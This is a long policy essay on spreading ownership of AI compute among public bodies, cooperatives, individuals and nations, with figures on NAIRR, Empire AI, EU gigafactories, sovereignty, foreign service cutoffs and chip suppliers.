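Gretzinger's main objection is that decentralised models are still trained on centralised hardware. The people who run a model can keep the present version, but someone with a large cluster decides whether there will be a new one. The current leading open-weight models support this, since Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the best one and Amazon, a hyperscaler, released the best American one. A town that wanted independence from the hyperscalers without relying on a Chinese company would be running Amazon's model.

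Open-weight releases could slow or stop for several reasons. A company may decide it can earn more by keeping its weights private. It may also attach conditions to a release. Moonshot's licence for K3 sets extra terms for model services above a certain revenue or number of users, and a large cooperative might reach that size. Open-weight developers may also need access to the leaders' models. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* describes a lull of more than two months in notable Chinese releases before K3.1 Pro, while American agencies and companies were acting against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. The release of K3.1 Pro weakens that conclusion but doesn't refute it, because one strong model isn't enough to tell how the next will fare.

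Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, so the loss would be gradual. If all open-weight releases had stopped on 3 December 2026 and proprietary models had kept improving, the best open-weight model would be about 15 months behind them a year later.

Whether a town needs the newest model depends on the job. For administration, a model that is a few years old is probably good enough. Processing permits or answering residents' letters doesn't get harder when a laboratory elsewhere has a better model, and a town could run the same weights for years if it kept supplying them with current rules and documents. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, including back-office work.

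A model used for self-defence should be judged against the attacker's model. Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber skills is more worrying than their smaller general lag. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Owners can use models like this to find and repair holes in their own systems (criminals can use them too), but an opponent with a newer model may find holes that theirs missed. People in a lawsuit or negotiation face the same disadvantage if the other side has better AI. Interconnects makes a similar point about commerce, where the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open ones are always catching up.

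Owners who want to be sure of getting a next model also need access to some training hardware. A scheme could put most of its money into local inference and pool the rest in one large cluster, or try to train across many smaller sites. Either way, its training capacity would have to keep growing to keep pace with leading models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in ten weeks. If that growth continued, the same cluster would need about a year to train the equivalent model one year later, not counting experiments.

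## Choosing the owners: public bodies, cooperatives or individuals

The owner of a town's server or a shared training cluster has to hold on to it through several generations of chips. Forms of ownership differ in who holds title, who decides what runs, who can sell the hardware and who pays when money is short. The table shows the usual arrangements, though a law or contract can change them. The last two rows are alternatives that leave the machines with the companies that have them now.

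| Form | Who has title | Who decides what runs | Who can sell | Who pays when money is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Agency, university or consortium | Its managers | The body, often with government approval | Taxpayers, or users through longer queues |
| Cooperative | The cooperative | A board that members elect | Members, by vote | Members, through higher charges |
| Individual entitlement | Each person | Each person, or whoever rents the share | Each person, unless the law forbids it | Each person |
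| Right of access | The company | The user, within the company's terms | The company | The company |
| Public equity stake | The company | The company's managers | The company sells machines, the fund sells shares | Everyone who receives dividends |

### Public bodies

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers time on computers that other organisations own. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The partners still own whatever they lend. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would give a million hours of time on H100 chips, equivalent to running 114 of them for a year. Researchers keep no hardware once they have used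 those hours.

No statute has established NAIRR. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* recounts that a federal task force recommended the pilot and President Biden launched it by executive order. President Trump revoked the order, but the pilot continued. In April 2026, senators reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, and the House version had passed its committee by June, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

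In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with a partner in Texas. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years and the pilot's users at about 900 research teams and educators. The award cannot be spent on buying or running the hardware that researchers use. Users will elect the chair and board of a forum that gives feedback, but the organisations that lend the machines will still control them.

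*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) estimates NAIRR's capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10^18 operations a second), or roughly 5,000 H100s. That is 0.025% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The 5,000 figure is slightly high, because at a quadrillion operations a second per chip, 3.77 exaFLOPS is about 3,800 H100s, or 0.019%. If the world's stock doubles in a year, it grows by NAIRR's entire capacity roughly every two hours.

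New York's Empire AI does buy machines. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in 2024 as a consortium of universities and research institutes, and it now has ten members, its own board, and funding from state grants and private gifts. CNYBJ, a central New York business journal, reported that the consortium would buy its own equipment and had more than $500 million in total backing, including up to $340 million of state capital. Its second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026 with over 300 research projects waiting, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). A permanent facility should follow by the end of 2027.

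Empire AI says Beta has 288 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which is about 720 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, the site that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has about 300,000, so Empire AI's *Who We Are* is far off in claiming that Beta provides computing power "typically available only to the largest technology companies". If all 300 waiting projects ran on Beta at once, they would have less than one chip each. Beta would do better as a fallback for public services. It has as many chips as 36 of the eight-chip town servers described earlier, enough to keep about 5,800 office staff working if a supplier cut them off. Spending the whole $500 million on machines at Beta's price would give New York about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.045% of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

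California has adopted a stricter definition of public ownership but has built much less. A 2025 law, SB-53, calls for a public cloud named CalCompute, inside the University of California if possible. The text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to operate it, so California would both own the platform and run it. But the CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature funds it, and a consortium of 14 unpaid members must then write a plan by 1 January 2027. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that the legislature had provided no money and that the consortium had no members. In July the campaigners, fundraising as CalCompute, were asking donors for $13,700 to write the plan themselves. The State of California's official list of reports due, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government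 Code*, still showed no plan in August.

Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some Californian colleges are building data centres and designing products to rival ChatGPT, while the public systems continue to work with commercial providers.

These programmes exist mainly to help researchers, not to restrain anyone, and they are far too small for withholding their computing power to matter. They do show that public owners depend on their funders, which is a problem if the scheme is meant to limit governments. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that overall federal science funding is set to fall in 2027 even as AI gets more. Empire AI is better protected because it has several funders. Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025)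 describes an expansion plan with $90 million in state capital, $50 million from new members and $25 million in operating money from the State University of New York over ten years. A consortium like this could probably hold out against the federal government for a while, but would find it much harder to hold out against New York's own government.

### Cooperatives

America's rural electric cooperatives are a well-tested example of ordinary people owning expensive infrastructure together. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to a few customers. The federal government began lending to cooperatives, and by the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had power. Nearly 900 electric cooperatives still operate, serving about 42 million people.

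Each member of an electric cooperative has one vote for the board, however much electricity they use. A member who moves away can't sell the membership to an investor, and selling the whole system usually requires a vote of the members. When money is short, the board raises rates. These rules have kept ownership spread among members for about 90 years, far longer than any AI ownership scheme has existed.

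A computing cooperative would start from a weaker position than the electric cooperatives, which had cheap federal loans that ran for decades and equipment that lasted about as long. Chips need replacing every few years. Members of the electric cooperatives also had no other electricity supplier, while members of a computing cooperative could switch to a cheap commercial service at any time. The town server described earlier costs about $1,200 a year for each of the 160 staff it supports. If 40 of them left, the charge for each of the rest would rise to about $1,600, encouraging more to leave. A cooperative could prevent this by having members commit to a fixed subscription for the life of the chips.

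The economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations, and Garrido-Merchán applies her findings to AI. Communities whose arrangements lasted tended to match what members could take to what they contributed, monitor use, and punish breaches in proportion to their seriousness. For a computing cooperative, this could mean charging members for the chip-hours they reserve and publishing who used them.

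Ostrom also found that large systems did better when organised in layers. Local computing cooperatives could run their own inference and jointly own a training cluster, much as many electric cooperatives jointly own the organisations that generate and transmit their power. But control can shift to the jointly owned organisations. Local electric cooperatives often sign decades-long contracts to buy nearly all their power from these organisations, and when Kit Carson Electric in New Mexico left its supplier, Tri-State, in 2016, the exit cost $37 million. Members of the local cooperatives may not notice such a shift, since turnout in board elections is often below 10%.

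Computing cooperatives exist on a small scale. Hostsharing, a German cooperative founded in 2000, runs servers for its members' websites and email. In Massachusetts, five universities share a computing centre in Holyoke that opened in 2012. Empire AI comes closer to a cooperative that owns AI chips, but its members are institutions and New York State provides most of the capital. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary residents can own and replace a large fleet of AI chips this way.

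### Entitlements for individuals

Giving each person a share of compute, as Altman suggested, would spread legal ownership as widely as possible. If a law divided a tenth of the world's compute, 2 million H100-equivalents, equally among 340 million Americans, each would get about 0.006 of an H100, or 52 hours of one chip's time a year. At $2 an hour, the price Hyperstack charged for older H100s, the share would rent for about $103 a year.

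Most people would have little reason to turn down the $103. A person who refuses loses the money without noticeably strengthening the national check on power. This is true even for people who value the check and would vote to preserve it. A single company could rent all the shares for about $35 billion a year at market prices, slightly less than the $37 billion a year that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX once all the hardware in their deal arrives. The company could offer more to anyone who hesitated.

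RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) uses Russia's experience in the 1990s to argue against handing out shares and in favour of a collective body that cannot easily sell its stake. But individual ownership can last if the law forbids people to sell their shares. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by creating corporations that received about 44 million acres, and gave Alaska Natives shares that they could not sell for 20 years. It later extended the ban for each corporation until that corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. More than 50 years later, Alaska Natives and their descendants still hold almost all the voting shares.

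A ban on selling an asset doesn't guarantee that its owners control how it is run. NANA, one of the Alaska Native corporations, owns the land at the Red Dog zinc mine, but the mining company Teck runs the mine. An entitlement to compute would therefore need limits on renting as well as on sale. The law could make every rental expire after a year, make longer promises unenforceable, and stop lenders from taking shares as collateral. It could also cap any one renter at, say, 5% of the pool, so that renting out the whole pool would take at least 20 renters. Regulators would then have to catch companies that rented through subsidiaries or friendly intermediaries.

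People could also assign their shares by default to a local cooperative, which would vote on what to run. This would overcome the main weakness of individual shares, because a cooperative with 50,000 members can negotiate, unlike one person with 52 chip-hours. But the scheme would then be mostly a cooperative, and the individual entitlement would determine who belongs to it.

RadicalxChange also considers partial common ownership for AI models, in which an owner names a price for an asset, pays a regular fee based on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. If lawmakers applied this to chips and let any company buy, it would undo dispersal, since a hyperscaler could force a town to sell its server by paying the declared price. The town could name a price too high for any buyer, but its fee would rise in proportion. RadicalxChange notes that the government could be the only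 permitted buyer, as in Taiwan's land system from 1954 to 1977. That would keep hyperscalers out, but it would give the state a standing right to buy machines whose distributed ownership is meant to limit its power.

### Rights to use hardware that companies own

Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, proposes regulating companies' compute as well as building public compute. Common-carriage duties, like those on telephone companies, would require cloud companies to serve customers without discrimination. Companies building data centres might also have to reserve "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and educational institutions to use as they choose, much as American cable companies had to provide public-access channels. Companies would also disclose how much compute they control, who gets it and on what pricing terms.

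These measures need supporting rules. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a company could get round a duty to serve everyone by charging some customers prohibitive prices, so the duty must cover prices too. Goodman's disclosure rule would help customers prove that a company had overcharged them. Sitaraman and Narechania also suggest barring cloud companies from selling AI models or applications, which would remove their reason to favour their own products. This ban would be easier to enforce, because regulators would only have to check which businesses a company was in.

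A right of access can restrain a company more than a small holding of hardware would. If a cloud company cut off a newspaper to punish it for its reporting, the newspaper could ask a court to restore its service under a common-carriage duty, which covers all of the company's capacity. A server of its own would keep only part of the newspaper's work going. Reserved credits can also provide much more computing power than public holdings. One per cent of the five hyperscalers' hardware at the end of 2025 was about 142,000 H100-equivalents, 28 times Nagar and Eaves's figure for NAIRR. A reserve set by law as a percentage of the whole fleet would grow with the fleet, and the companies would pay to replace the chips.

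The right has to be quickly enforceable, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in seconds, while a lawsuit may take months. The newspaper might therefore want its own server as well, to keep essential work going until the court rules. Credit holders also have nothing to withhold, because the company can use any machines they stop using.

Access rights are much weaker against a government, because they depend on laws that the government can change or ignore. American broadband regulation shows how quickly rules can change even in ordinary politics. The Federal Communications Commission classed broadband companies as common carriers in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and restored the classification in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. A town's ownership of its server also depends on law, but the town at least has the machine in its building.

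### Public stakes in AI companies

Shares in AI companies would give the public income and possibly votes, but ownership of very few machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the public fund in Senator Sanders's bill would control the developers while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others kept the hardware. The fund's 50% stake could still change what the developers do with the compute they rent, but the 5% stake that Altman has reportedly discussed with the Trump administration probably could not.

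*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a government with a stake in AI companies would be less willing to regulate them, and notes that the Trump administration became more supportive of Intel after taking 10% of it. But the essay also notes that Britain promoted electric cars despite its revenue from taxing fossil fuels, and that governments both tax cigarettes and control them tightly. A stake probably weakens regulation somewhat, but other political pressures can outweigh that effect.

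A controlling stake creates a larger problem for anyone worried about rulers who no longer need their people. It would put much of the AI industry in a single fund, and whoever controlled the government might come to control that fund. Participants in RadicalxChange's discussions worried that such funds become less trustworthy as they grow, and that a public receiving dividends might stop objecting to how companies use AI. Governments can also cut the dividends. Alaska's Permanent Fund, the model for the 5% proposal, has paid residents from its investments since 1982, but in 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A wealth fund is a reasonable way to share money from AI, but it is a weaker check on power than a cooperative that runs its own machines.

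### Early signs of failure

A public body can lose its independence while it still owns its machines, because its funder can influence what runs on them. The first sign is likely to be a condition on new funding or a change in how the body selects projects. NSF will review the NAIRR centre after 24 months, and any renewal depends partly on the programme's priorities. Bruch reports that the centre's deputy director already describes it as aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House science initiative. Such close ties may be harmless for research, but they would undermine a body meant to resist the White House. A useful measure of dependence is the share of the budget that comes from the largest funder, which for Empire AI is up to about two-thirds.

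Towns and cooperatives are more likely to end up with idle machines. Empire AI has a long queue, but a town that buys a server may find that its staff prefer a newer commercial model. The warning sign is that the town's chips run for fewer hours while its spending on outside AI services rises. California's colleges could track both figures, since they use their own systems alongside commercial ones. Idle machines are costly, and an owner who can't keep them busy will be tempted to let a larger company run or rent them.

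An owner that hires a company to run its machines keeps legal title but may lose the ability to operate them, which leaves the contractor to decide what runs. Early signs may include engineers leaving without being replaced or a contract renewal that draws only one bidder. The owner can test its ability once a year by locking the contractor out for a weekend and having its own staff restart the service from stored weights.

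Sales often begin as leases, so in a scheme of individual entitlements, regulators should watch how much of the pool the largest renter and its subsidiaries hold, and how many people rent to the same company year after year. For a cooperative, the warning signs are longer leases to outsiders, loans that let a lender take the chips, and proposals to lower the vote needed for a sale. Members can still vote against such changes, but after a sale they would have to buy the machines back at the market price.

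## Spreading hardware across countries

National governments can pay for far more hardware than towns or cooperatives can, and they have courts, police and borders to protect it. Many are building or subsidising data centres so that they depend less on American companies. If enough succeed, it will be harder for any one state or company to dictate to the rest. But a government that no longer needs foreign suppliers may be freer to act against its own citizens.

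### Country shares in 2025 and 2026

The United States hosted nearly 75% of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate based on customs records, which track advanced AI chips well because companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan and then have to export them. It finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

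The American share is rising. The United States acquired 78% of the compute that countries added in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18% of the total, so its average chip has roughly half the performance of the average chip elsewhere.

Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made that comparison in June 2026, when the campus had about 686,000 H100-equivalents. By October it had 818,000, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

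China's large sites are also much smaller than America's. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and its mix of chips from Huawei's sales. They put the campus at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would make the share about 5.5%. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

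China probably has more hardware than these site counts show. Epoch AI finds data centres largely through company announcements and news reports, which are scarcer in China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in similar data as a lower bound. Known large sites are also only part of the total, with the 60 or so largest accounting for about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

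These figures show where the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many clusters rent out capacity over the internet, so their users may be in another country.

### What governments are building

The European Union is upgrading public supercomputers into "AI factories" for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. A second programme would create much larger "gigafactories" to train and run very large models. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* gives the official sizes as up to 25,000 additional H100-equivalents for an AI factory and at least 100,000 for a gigafactory. The EU had chosen 19 AI factories by October 2025. The largest machine among them, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

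The EU opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It hopes to raise more than €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened. France planned to contribute about €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. The New Carlisle campus cost about $48,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, €30 billion would pay for all seven sites at roughly the minimum size, and €1 billion would pay for about a quarter of one.

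India's AI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, subsidises the use of chips owned by Indian cloud companies and buys very few itself. Researchers and start-ups pay around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 chips of various makes. Even if every one matched an H100, they would provide only about 0.2% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of that year. Google, meanwhile, is spending $15 billion on its own data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam.

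The Gulf states have much bigger plans. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. It is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, due in 2026, could power roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents after allowing for cooling, more than any public machine in Europe has. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain aims to have about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

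Norway, a middle power with cheap hydroelectricity, is attracting foreign companies. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* describes a site in the far north where Nscale, a British company, probably owns the chips and Microsoft will probably use them. ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker* reports that in 2025 OpenAI also announced a site near Narvik for 100,000 Nvidia chips, in partnership with Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker. Switzerland has a much smaller machine, Alps, but a public institution owns and runs it. Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens.

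| Programme | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | JUPITER, about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and smaller machines | Up to 25,000 more at each of 19 sites |
| EU gigafactories | None | At least 100,000 at each of up to seven sites, by mid-2028 |
| India's AI Mission | About 38,000 chips of mixed types (late 2025) | 20,000 more chips, announced in February 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | None at the end of 2025 | 200 megawatts in 2026, rising to 1,000 |
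| Norway, Microsoft site at Narvik | None in August 2026 | 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 |
| Switzerland, Alps | About 10,800 H100-equivalents | – |

The figures in the planned column deserve scepticism, especially those for the gigafactories. *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Andrei Stan, 2026) reports a target of mid-2028, which leaves under two years to choose sites, connect them to the grid and raise most of the money. Even if the EU meets that target, seven gigafactories of the minimum size would have 700,000 H100-equivalents in total, fewer than New Carlisle had in October 2026. Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will have 1.75 million by early 2028.

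### Four degrees of sovereignty

These projects give states very different amounts of control, though politicians call all of them "sovereign". A state has the least control if the site is only on its soil. It has more if a national body owns the chips, and still more if national staff also operate them. It is fully independent only if the site can run without foreign chips, software or licences.

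| Programme | National site | National owner | National operator | Free of foreign technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Microsoft site at Narvik | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Stargate UAE | Yes | At least partly, through G42 | No | No |
| India's AI Mission | Yes | Mostly, through private companies | Mostly | No |
| EU gigafactories | Yes | Depends on the winning bids | Depends on the winning bids | No |
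| EU AI factories | Yes | Yes, often jointly with the EU | Yes | No |
| Switzerland, Alps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China, Horinger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly |

A country can have its own AI hardware without the state owning it. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls sovereign AI projects, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of that hardware. A government can still direct private owners on its territory by law, while they keep some independence from it.

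Horinger shows that pursuing full independence takes more power and money. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its operating buildings at 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion. For each H100-equivalent, the site needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 and cost about 65% more than New Carlisle. China also still relies on some foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips this could fall to around 1% by 2028. Other countries can't easily become independent by buying Chinese chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put its export plans on hold, and a country that did buy Huawei's chips would depend on China instead of America.

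Most countries should probably own and operate machines with foreign chips rather than try to make the chips themselves. If the United States stopped selling chips to Switzerland, the Alps supercomputer would keep running until its parts wore out, giving the Swiss a few years to find another supplier or settle the dispute. By contrast, if Microsoft left the data center in Narvik, Norway would be left with only a building and a power connection.

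The country that supplies the chips also has limited control over how they are used. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American hardware is helping Chinese models spread. A supplier can refuse the next shipment, but it has little say over which model runs on chips it has already sold, unless the contract or licence sets conditions.

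### Foreign law and cut-off services

An American company's data centre in Frankfurt is subject to German law, but the company is also subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 Microsoft France's director of legal affairs told a French senator that he could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. US sanctions can go further and forbid an American company to serve someone at all.

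Governments or companies have withdrawn digital services across borders in several documented cases. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

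In July 2025 Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. The EU sanctions disrupted an Indian company's service from an American supplier, even though neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within about a week.

Governments have also withdrawn services to pressure other states. In March 2025, while the United States was pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images on an American government platform. It restored access within about a week, after Ukraine had agreed to a proposed ceasefire. The United States had also paused military aid and intelligence sharing, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of losing the images.

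A country benefits from having an alternative to foreign AI services, as China did in July 2024. When OpenAI blocked Chinese developers from its service, Alibaba and other Chinese companies offered to move those developers to Chinese models. Many could switch because these models and the machines to run them already existed.

No American cloud company has yet cut off an entire allied country. Doing so would cost the company a lot of revenue and encourage every other foreign customer to leave. A cutoff is more plausible for individual officials, courts and companies that a foreign government dislikes, and they might need only a modest amount of hardware to keep working.

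Local operators offer some protection. Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software in its own data centres with its own staff. An American order to stop serving a French ministry would not apply to Bleu directly. But the order could still stop Microsoft from sending updates, which would make the software less secure over time.

### National hardware and citizens' rights

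Hardware under national control would give a state a fallback if a foreign company threatened to cut off service. The eight-chip town server described earlier is equivalent to about 20 H100s and supports 160 office staff, or eight per H100. At that ratio, seven minimum-size gigafactories could serve about 5.6 million people, nearly 3% of the EU's roughly 200 million workers. Most businesses would still need foreign services, but many ministries, hospitals and utilities could keep going if they had priority. That would make the threat of a cutoff much less frightening.

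Gigafactories would do less to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign model developers. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about five months to repeat the training of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing at its recent pace, a leading model in mid-2028 will need more than a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4 did. Europe could train useful models of its own, but they would lag behind the leading ones.

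The same independence could remove a restraint on governments. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft could cut off the unit's services because it owned the machines, and its employees and customers abroad could press it to do so. If the unit had used its own data centre, it would not have needed Microsoft's permission.

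Foreign companies don't reliably protect people from governments, though. Companies that want to stay in a country usually obey its government. In 2018, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a service run by a state-owned company to comply with Chinese law. Microsoft acted in the Israeli case only after a newspaper investigation.

Public ownership can give citizens new legal protection. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states when they implement EU law, but that not every decision by a private company can be challenged under the Charter. A person cut off by a public operator may therefore have a stronger case than one cut off by a cloud company. The paper also argues that the risk to rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque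 and nobody can effectively review them. A national data centre under one ministry could easily meet all four conditions.

In the Gulf, the danger to citizens is more immediate. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Putting more hardware in Abu Dhabi improves an index of concentration across countries, but it also gives more control to a ruling family that voters can't remove. If a scheme is meant to limit rulers' power, that should arguably still count as a loss.

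Democracies could borrow from how Germany protects public broadcasting. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped the federal government from setting up a television company under its control. In 2014 the court ruled that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on a public broadcaster's supervisory bodies. Households pay for the service through a separate charge, and an independent commission recommends the amount. When one state blocked an increase, the court imposed it in 2021.

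A national compute body could have the same limit on government seats and a levy that lasts through several generations of chips. The law could also require a court order before the police or intelligence services use the machines, and let an outside auditor see the records of what ran on them. No single government paid for most of JUPITER. The EU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each.

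This arrangement works only while courts are independent and governments obey them. Poland also had rules to protect its public broadcasters, but within weeks of taking office in 2015, a new government passed a law that let a minister appoint their heads. The German model would slow down a government that wanted to take over a compute body and make the attempt visible, but it would not stop a government that already controlled the courts.

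### Separate fleets or a coalition

Small countries can afford more hardware together than separately, and several already share supercomputers. A coalition may also protect citizens better than hardware owned by one country, because other members can object if a government misuses its share. The EU suspended about €6 billion of funding for Hungary in 2022 over corruption and the rule of law. A computing coalition could similarly suspend a member's time on shared machines, but it would have much less control over machines on that member's soil.

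The history of uranium enrichment, another expensive technology that few countries possess, suggests how to design a coalition. In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion and acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a company with an enrichment plant in France. Relations broke down after Iran's 1979 revolution, and despite its stake, Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop uranium enrichment together. Their company, Urenco, built plants in all three countries, and major decisions need the agreement of all three governments. The partnership has lasted more than 50 years. A computing coalition could likewise put machines in every member country and require unanimity to sell them or move them abroad. Day-to-day use should not need unanimity, because one hostile member could then shut everyone down. Each member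 could have a fixed share of the computing power to use without asking the others.

Which countries join a coalition matters as much as its rules. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies, including the United States, to pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains to stay ahead of authoritarian states. This plan might restrain China but would do little to restrain the United States. If every country except China joined, the United States would have about 80% of the coalition's compute on its soil, and American companies would own part of the rest.

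A coalition without the United States or China would have at most 18% of world compute within its borders, including the machines that American companies own or rent there. It could build enough capacity to keep its members' essential services running through a cut-off. To retaliate against the United States for imposing one, its members would probably need leverage other than data centres, such as the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

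## Getting chips from a few suppliers

A scheme for spreading AI hardware can create a thousand owners, but nearly all of them would buy chips that the same few companies design and make. Those companies, and the governments that regulate them, could decide which owners get replacement chips. This would weaken the scheme more if suppliers could also switch off machines that owners already have.

### From design to server

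A chip starts as a design that specifies billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five designers by the computing power they shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost two-thirds of the total. Google came second, but it keeps most of its chips for itself and its cloud customers, so a town could rent them more easily than buy them.

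A factory prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project the circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, does most of the fabrication. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at 72.5%. That figure includes chips for phones, cars and other products, and its share of AI chips is higher. TSMC makes Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips and, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), almost all the big cloud companies' custom chips.

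The processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of one another. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) gives their market shares for the second quarter of 2026, but their ranking may already have changed. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026).

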